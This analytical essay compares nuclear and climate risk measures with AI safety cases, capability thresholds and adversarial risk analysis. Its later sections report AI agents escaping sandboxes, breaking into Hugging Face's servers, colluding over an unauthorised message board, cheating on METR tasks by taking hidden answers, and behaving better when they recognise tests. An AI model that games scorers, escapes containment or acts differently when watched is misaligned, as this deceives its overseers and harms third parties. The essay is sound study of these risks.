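A reactor changes slowly, and British operators must update their safety documents whenever they make significant changes. A saved model is easier to keep as licensed because the file doesn't corrode or wear out, but developers soon replace or retrain it, and customers connect it to new tools. A model under review during training changes continuously. The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. A regulator could still approve a saved version of a model, but the approval would provide little evidence about the safety of the next version.

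Containment is possible during development but has sometimes failed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely only on sandboxes (isolated computing environments). OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors their behaviour, and has its strongest models search for ways out. In September, before these changes were complete, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that outside evaluators found several more vulnerabilities in October, and that OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

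OpenAI's layers are a form of defence in depth, but it is doubtful that they are independent. A model that is good at finding software flaws might get past both its sandbox and its monitoring system, which would make that skill a common cause of both failures. Models are even harder to contain after release, especially if people can download them.

AI is easier to shut down than a reactor in one respect. Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and around 15 megawatts a day later. Without cooling, this decay heat can melt the core, as it did at Fukushima. An AI model has no equivalent of decay heat, so cutting the power is enough to stop that copy. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after the September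 incident and resumed on 1 October.

The nearest counterparts to decay heat are effects outside the model that remain after it is switched off. An agent may already have installed programs on other computers, and hospitals or businesses may have come to depend on it. American agencies have issued voluntary guidance on the first problem, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down undesired behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. Dependence has no such remedy, and the harm from switching AI off grows as more of society adopts it.

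For PRA, these differences amount to a difference in kind. An analyst who cannot list the main accident sequences, or derive credible probabilities for them, cannot calculate a sound overall risk. Measured failure rates can fill part of the gap for narrow, repeatable tasks, but not for slow social harms or abilities that have yet to appear. Defence in depth requires less knowledge of possible failures, because a layer can stop a failure that nobody foresaw. AI makes independent layers harder to build, which so far looks like a difference in degree.

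### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have turned to safety cases, which require neither a complete list of failures nor a single risk figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed. The operator chooses how to argue that its system is safe, and assessors look for gaps in the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

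*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards prevent a harm it could otherwise cause, or that it can be trusted not to cause the harm even though it is able to. Tests can support an inability argument fairly directly, but the argument no longer works once a model gains the ability. As models improve, developers will therefore depend more on control and trustworthiness arguments.

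Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would need to be in each part of a small argument. They used a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. An argument with 70 such parts would need 99.93% in each. Each additional claim therefore weakens the argument, unlike each additional generator, which made the reactor look safer. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and a developer could reach the required confidence more easily by supporting one claim with several different arguments.

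Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation, engineers develop a safety case alongside the design and use it until the aircraft is retired. They consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence. AI safety cases have mostly been arguments for releasing a finished model because tests found nothing seriously wrong. The danger is "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a related worry and thinks developers would do better to gather evidence than to write a case for a conclusion.

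As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that follows a hazard through the model's whole life. If training data contains information useful for making weapons, for example, the developer would first consider what it could remove. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Assessors could question each of these decisions.

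A list of possible failures would not settle how much risk is acceptable. British practice allows an operator to stop adding safety measures when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI, while noting that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. If so, no expense would be disproportionate, and the principle would never allow a developer to stop.

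OpenAI moved towards the engineers' position in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens behaviour which earns a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

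The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They should also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and stop work if it exceeds that limit. They should keep records that an agent cannot alter and run a live monitor that can pause training before harm occurs, much as a reactor shuts itself down. The guidelines answer part of the criticism because they apply before a model is finished, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, so they do not amount to a safety case for the model's whole life. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that they would be enough but thinks that full adoption would put developers far ahead of current practice.

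By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would notice if they tried. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they will have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access.

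These arrangements differ most from reactor licensing in who can refuse permission. A British nuclear operator submits its safety case to a regulator that can withhold a licence, whereas OpenAI chose its own assessors and decides whether to proceed. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), describes a later OpenAI proposal that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. That would resemble a licence condition, but the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce it or what part governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. The power companies' institute had a similar purpose, but its inspectors worked alongside a regulator that could shut a plant down.

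## Single-number measures of risk and their absence for AI

It is easier for a regulator to decide when to close a plant if a single number summarizes the plant's risk, and the same is true of decisions about a whole bank or country. The regulator can then set a limit, compare safety measures, and hold operators to account when the number gets worse. Banking supervisors use the capital ratio, a bank's own funds as a share of its risk-weighted assets, and climate negotiators use tonnes of carbon dioxide. American reactor regulators use core damage frequency, the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year of operation. There is no agreed measure of this kind for AI.

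### How regulators use core damage frequency

Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of sudden death and of death from cancer. Checking this directly would mean modelling winds, evacuations and radiation doses. The frequency of core damage, which comes earlier in an accident, is easier to calculate, so the NRC uses it as a stand-in for the cancer goal, as Siu and colleagues explain. For the sudden-death goal, it uses the frequency of large releases that come too early for people to escape.

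The NRC's target is fewer than 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The NRC also uses accident frequency to judge proposed changes. An operator that wants more time to repair a generator, for example, calculates the frequency with and without the change, and the NRC treats an increase of about one per million reactor-years as small. The difference is often more reliable than either total. If the analysts overlooked fires that add 20 per million in both cases, both totals would be too low but the difference would still be right.

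After an incident, NRC staff calculate how likely it was to have led to core damage, and the agency generally sends a larger inspection team when the probability is higher. Risk assessments have also led to new rules. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a set time, because assessments had shown how much such blackouts contributed to the overall risk.

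Regulators can also add the figures up. Siu and colleagues put the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 5% per decade. Studies from the mid-1990s implied about 10%. The estimate fell partly because plants improved and partly because analysts refined their models.

### The dispute over the accident record

Analysts can build the frequency up from the failure rates of parts, as PRA does, or divide past accidents by years of operation. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, took the second approach, as did Raju. Their results are far higher than most operators' and manufacturers' own estimates:

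| Who made the estimate | Basis | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years worldwide | 525 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 accidents in 14,766 reactor-years worldwide | 271 |
| American operators | PRAs of 61 reactors | 4 to 100, typically 50 |
| Japanese operators | PRAs of 11 reactors, excluding floods and earthquakes | 0.75 to 4.3 |
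| Westinghouse | PRA of its new AP1000 design | 0.5 |

The two accident counts differ mainly because of what counts as an accident. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once, since a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. They include a 1967 British accident that Raju leaves out, and omit two French accidents and one in East Germany that he includes. Because there are so few events, their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 74 to 693 per million, and Raju's figure falls well within it.

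Raju compares manufacturers' safety claims for new reactor designs with the historical record. If every reactor so far had been as safe as Westinghouse says the AP1000 is, the chance of even one accident would have been less than 1%, but there were eight. This rules out such a low accident frequency for the reactors that have operated, but Westinghouse claims it only for its new design. For that claim to be true, the AP1000 would have to be about a thousand times safer than the historical average.

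Raju anticipates this reply by letting the accident frequency fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, and he still finds almost no chance that the manufacturers are right. However, he assumes that safety has improved by a factor of 50 at most since the first commercial reactors. A frequency of 0.5 per million today would then mean no more than 25 per million at the start, which is far too low to explain eight accidents. This limit largely determines his result, although he notes that readers can choose another. His calculation does show that the manufacturers can be right only if safety has improved by much more than a factor of 50.

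Experience cannot confirm that they have achieved it. To be 95% confident of a frequency below 0.5 per million reactor-years, the industry would need about six million reactor-years without an accident, or some 15,000 years with 400 reactors. An early accident, however, could discredit the figure. Raju also takes the debate over who should pay for accidents as a sign that the industry doesn't trust such figures commercially. That is weaker evidence, because a company might think an accident extremely unlikely and still refuse to bear a loss that would bankrupt it.

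The NRC objects to pooled statistics for a different reason. Dividing all accidents by all reactor-years treats reactors as if they were identical and never changed. Siu and colleagues point out that designs, sites and national rules differ, and that operators have modified their plants after accidents. Even among American boiling-water reactors, estimates vary twentyfold. The researchers still see some value in the pooled figures, since a large gap between these and the modelled estimates can prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

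Rose and Sweeting provide some support for the claim that plants improve, estimating that known incidents and accidents of all sizes fell from 10 per thousand reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. But an improvement of that size would not close the tenfold gap between Raju's figure and the typical American estimate. The incident data are also patchy. The United States had 54 known accidents, compared with about 15 expected at the rate elsewhere, and Rose and Sweeting cannot tell whether American reactors had more accidents or the public heard about more of them.

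The American record alone is compatible with the typical American estimate of 50 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, but also with a true frequency several times higher. Plants of the usual American type have had only one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the typical estimate were right, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%.

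The NRC's 1975 study had also arrived at 50 per million, but the NRC disowned the study's overall risk figures in 1978. Siu and colleagues call the resemblance to today's figures largely coincidental, since the 1975 study did not quantify the risk from earthquakes or from fires and floods inside the plant. Later studies gave ranges whose upper end was often ten or more times the lower. Even these ranges usually covered only uncertainty about the inputs, leaving out errors in the model itself, sabotage and ageing.

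Estimates from Japan show how much an analyst's choices can affect the result. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Japanese pressurised-water reactors with American ones of the same generation. The Japanese frequencies averaged 2.5 per million, while the American ones averaged 24 per million. Equipment that Japan added after Fukushima might account for a factor of two. Japanese analysts also assume lower failure rates for several important parts, in some cases by a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed, but they concluded that a low figure is not a direct measure of safety. They worry that operators could use it to justify leaving a plant as it is.

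Core damage frequency is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same plant using the same model. It is a poor way to compare reactor safety between countries, and a very low value for a new design is almost impossible to test.

### The carbon budget

Climate policy has a summary number because the warming caused by carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions, known as the carbon budget.

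The world had warmed by about 1.07°C by the 2010s, leaving 0.43°C before the 1.5°C limit. Allowing roughly 0.1°C for other gases leaves 0.33°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that allows about 730 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the middle of that decade, of which people had emitted some 200 billion by the end of 2019. After small corrections, the IPCC's budget from the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, that would last about 12 years.

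The budget is less exact than this arithmetic suggests. Subtracting six years of emissions leaves about 250 billion tonnes, but the Global Carbon Project, which updates the calculation each year, estimated that 170 billion remained at the start of 2026. The budget also measures warming rather than harm, so governments can agree on it and still disagree about how dangerous 1.5°C would be.

Carbon dioxide emissions work as a common measure because tonnes of the gas, unlike reactors, are interchangeable. A billion tonnes adds about 0.00045°C of warming whether it comes from Indian power stations or American cars, and almost regardless of the year it is emitted. Negotiators can therefore hold each country responsible for its share without modelling every chimney separately.

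### Capability thresholds for AI

AI regulation's closest equivalent to counting tonnes of carbon is counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so models below the threshold are becoming more capable over time.

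AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

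A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how often people will misuse the model or how much damage would follow. Astra's level would have been the same if OpenAI had given every customer full access, but the risk would have been much greater. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. A company can still use a threshold as a limit and test for it before release, but it is little help in deciding whether a model with strong hacking skills is more dangerous than one that gives modest help with pathogens.

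Many thresholds are also vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. California's law on frontier AI specifies the size of a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not its maximum acceptable probability. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining the term.

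One response has been to adapt PRA. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that sorts possible hazards by a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and by the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. They assign each path to a band of risk instead of a single probability, and record the assumptions behind it. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. Bands can help a developer set priorities, but two teams could put the same system in different bands, with no accident record to show which was right.

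### Estimating the cost of AI-enabled cybercrime

Murray and colleagues went further and tried to calculate expected losses. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those leading into it. For each kind of attack, the expected annual damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

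To succeed, an attacker must complete a series of steps, such as breaking in and running malicious code. The probability of success is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the steps before it, much as in a reactor's event tree.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises all four factors by 30%, the loss rises to about $57 million, because 1.3⁴ is nearly 2.9. Disagreements about the factors multiply in the same way, so if one expert's estimate of each factor is twice another's, their estimates of the total loss will differ sixteenfold.

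Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system able to complete a task of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and revise them. To cover all the scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

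The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. A hypothetical AI able to complete every task raised it much further. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently benefit beginners more than skilled criminals, or vice versa.

The estimates are rough. For the ransomware scenario, human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI able to do harder tasks, which makes little sense because that AI could do the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Publishing the numbers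 is still useful because critics can identify which input they dispute, which they cannot do with a verbal judgement of "high risk".

### Why researchers have not agreed on a method

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass harm and some forms of loss of control. The most basic difficulty they identify is validating risk models. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes that researchers want to predict have not happened, and few near-misses are well documented. Researchers can test whether a model is consistent and how much its output changes when they vary the inputs, but a model can pass both tests and still be wrong.

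A single-number measure of AI risk would also lack good inputs. Most tests of AI systems were designed to compare products, so they show that a system has a skill but not how often someone will use it successfully against a defended target. Researchers fill the gap with expert judgement, but few people know both AI and, say, the practical work of making a pathogen. Using AI models as the experts would be cheaper but circular, because the systems under assessment would be estimating their own danger.

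Researchers also disagree about how to build the models. Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45, so a realistic model soon needs more data than anyone has. A simpler model may leave out most of the ways things could go wrong, so its total is a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is acceptable for choosing between safeguards, but not for showing that a system is safe.

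Workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models rather than one. If models with different estimates of total damage all rank safeguard A above safeguard B, a developer has good reason to choose A. Reactor regulators benefit in a similar way from comparing two versions of a plant. In both cases the ranking may be sound even if the totals are wrong, provided the models do not share a mistake.

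### A young field or an unmeasurable risk?

AI may lack an agreed single-number measure of risk only because it is young. Power reactors had been running since the 1950s, and the industry had accumulated 391 reactor-years by 1969, but the first full PRA came in 1975. Detailed models of fires followed a serious fire at an Alabama plant that year. It took until around 1990 for a French study to show that a reactor could be about as dangerous during shutdown as at full power. Chatbots based on large language models reached a mass public only in late 2022, so it would be surprising, judging by the nuclear timetable, if AI already had a reliable measure. Regulators also licensed reactors for two decades without such a measure, so its absence does not rule out regulating AI.

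Reliance on expert guesses does not settle whether AI risk differs in kind either. Siu and colleagues report that early probabilistic risk assessments used expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would begin, and later statistics showed that the experts had been too pessimistic. But engineers could make that correction because the events that start accidents were common enough to count. Pumps and valves also fail often and are similar enough across plants to treat as exchangeable, even though whole reactors are not.

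Cybercrime produces data comparable to records of pump failures. Attacks happen constantly, and many involve the same steps, so better records should improve risk estimates. These records will go out of date faster, because attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Investigators also rarely record whether criminals used AI, and as its use spreads they will lose the baseline of attacks made without AI that they need for comparison. These problems make measurement more expensive and less exact, which is a difference in degree from other technological risks.

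Loss of control is harder to measure. Researchers could study lesser incidents, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment, as the NRC studies events that might have led to core damage. The NRC can estimate how likely each event was to do so because it has a model of everything else that would have had to go wrong. No comparable model exists for AI, and test results may mislead if a system behaves differently during tests. Better theory and more incidents might eventually make such estimates possible for AI.

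The gradual loss of human influence has no countable event equivalent to core damage in a nuclear reactor. A cumulative measure, like the carbon budget, would suit it better. Labour's share of national income is an obvious candidate, but in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise before they collapse, so the same wage level could occur on the way up or down. Governments can turn a temperature limit into an emissions limit because warming rises steadily with each tonne of carbon dioxide. Without a similarly stable relationship between an indicator and the loss of influence, more years of data would not give regulators a number they could safely use as a limit.

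## Hazards that respond to their safeguards

Engineers can estimate the probability of an earthquake or a pump failure at a reactor without changing it. Terrorists, however, can study the defences against them and choose their targets accordingly. If AI systems also respond to tests and safeguards, a developer could measure their failures carefully and still get a misleading estimate of the risk.

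### When an estimate changes the risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Department of Homeland Security adopted PRA, a method from reactor engineering, to decide which terrorist attacks to defend against. Its analysts estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it would succeed, and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that using these estimates can make the public less safe, because attackers may act on the estimates or on information the analysts lack.

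Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because he expects the government to be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he carries out the third. The ranking is self-defeating, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might attempt whatever the experts think most likely to succeed. Their estimate is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have predicted the attack equally well.

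The attacker can also choose when to strike. If conditions favour an attack on one day in ten, an attacker who strikes at random will succeed about 10% of the time, but one who can recognise a good day and waits for it will succeed almost every time. The probability of success therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which an inspector cannot assess by examining the target.

### Two cities and one budget

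Keeping the estimates secret would prevent the attacker from exploiting them, but Brown and Cox's main example works even then. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, such as attacks on different port cities. Both sides believe that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 in either city. The attacker wants only to succeed, and these defences limit the deaths without making an attack less likely to succeed.

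If he can learn nothing more, he chooses B. Defending B heavily gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 lives, and splitting the budget gives 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000, so the defender should put the whole budget into B.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will succeed. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it will fail, so he turns to A, which has a 0.3 chance of success. If the defender has left A unprotected, the expected loss is 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 lives. Splitting the budget reduces it to (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000.

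The expected losses in lives, including the case where he can research both attacks and prefers A if both would work, are:

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The cities, the budget and the defender's information are the same in every column. Only the attacker's opportunity to do research differs, and an event tree built for a reactor has no branch for it. The research matters only if it could change his choice. For example, if it could only move his estimate for B to 0.8 or 0.4, and his estimate for A never rose above 0.35, he would attack B whatever he found.

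Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, because they will abandon attacks they can see would fail. Their figures give this limited support. An attacker who learns nothing always strikes, and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can research both options strikes only 72% of the time, but every one of those attacks succeeds.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But elite attackers, who succeed about half the time, have nearly always chosen A, while ordinary attackers, who succeed only about a tenth of the time, have made almost all the attempts at B. Within each group, B succeeds about twice as often as A: 91% against 50% for the elite, and 10% against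 5% for the rest. Pushing attackers from A towards B would therefore help them. (The 91% comes from just 11 attacks, so a real analyst ought to be wary of it.)

### The case for keeping probabilities

Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 article in which Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended using PRA for terrorism. Ezell's group argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a storm, so terrorism needs no different kind of probability. In a later letter, Ezell and Collins wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. They added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work on real problems.

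In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Ezell had also pointed to the high accuracy standards of a military system for forecasting political crises. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system, which found that a crude model could nearly meet the standards by predicting that whatever was happening would continue, even though such a model misses the start of every conflict.

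The counterexample refutes the claim that terrorists and storms need no different treatment, but it does not show that probabilities are useless against an adversary. In the two-city example, let q be the chance that the attacker can research B. Expected deaths are then 60,000 + 120,000q if B is heavily defended and 120,000 + 24,000q if the budget is split. Splitting is better only if q is above 62.5%, so a good estimate of what the attacker can find out would be valuable. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* took a position between the two camps, judging event trees alone insufficient for terrorism.

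### Modelling the adversary

Analysts can include the adversary's choices in several ways, each of which needs different information. Brown and Cox favour robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know and picks the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the table above, this means splitting the budget. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, however, the split leads to twice as many deaths as defending B.

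Game theory instead looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. The usual versions assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both sides assign the same probabilities to them. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they know. They propose adversarial risk analysis, which works from the point of view of one decision-maker, here the defender. The defender models the attacker's decision, assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs, and uses these to calculate how likely each attack is to be chosen.

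Rios and Rios Insua illustrate this with a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one type of terrorist and a 20% chance that it faces another, with different aims. Terrorists of the first type will try to guess whether marshals are aboard, so the government must estimate what they expect it to do, which may depend on what they think it expects of them. In principle this regress never ends. Rios and Rios Insua stop it at the point where the government has no more information to use, assign a deliberately vague probability there, and check whether changing that probability would change the advice.

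Methods for dealing with adversaries replace the reactor engineer's main source of evidence, the frequency of past failures, with assumptions about what the adversary wants and knows. To apply these methods to AI, a developer would first need to know whether the system has anything that works like an aim.

### Passive, adaptive and strategic hazards

Hazards differ in how they respond to a safeguard:

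| Type of hazard | Response to a safeguard | Example | Value of past failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | An earthquake | Good while conditions stay the same |
| Adaptive | Changes under pressure, without planning to | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Declines as the hazard changes |
| Strategic | Learns about the safeguard and chooses actions to get past it | A terrorist | Can vanish once the adversary learns of the safeguard |

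AI systems can belong in more than one row. Training is an adaptive process, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If exploiting a flaw in a test scores well, training will favour the exploit, even though nothing in the system planned it. A trained model can also make plans while it carries out a task, and those plans may take into account the safeguards around it.

A system can also be strategic within a narrow domain. A chess program anticipates its opponent's replies and sets traps, but it doesn't plan for anything beyond the board. Similarly, an AI agent might try to outwit the program that marks its answers without trying to outwit the people who run the agent. Developers therefore need to know which safeguards a system takes into account and for what purpose, not just whether it is "strategic".

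### Systems that recognise tests

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about it, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, in which case that part would disappear in ordinary use.

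METR (2026) ran into a related problem in June 2026 while measuring the abilities of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden strategies to get a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same standard set-up. In one task, it obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer.

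METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A rule that applied to models with a horizon above 50 hours would cover this model under two of the three treatments, but not under METR's own. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, which may understate what it could do if it tried. Counting it as success credits the model with solving problems it had bypassed. METR considered none of the figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

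METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct, and had avoided training the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR reasoned that if the company could catch this behaviour, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

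Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and monitors catch 90% of cases, so the developer sees a rate of 9%. After retraining, the developer sees 0.9%. Misbehaviour may have fallen to 1% of tasks, with monitors still catching 90% of it, or it may still be at 10%, with monitors now catching only 9% of it. The developer can't tell which from the observed rate alone and needs another way to find out.

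### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during an OpenAI test. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

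Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve by the permitted route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Few agents gave up, and the main participants were those with the most computing effort available for reasoning.

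Within hours the agents had found a way to get the correct answers by cheating. They continued for days because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

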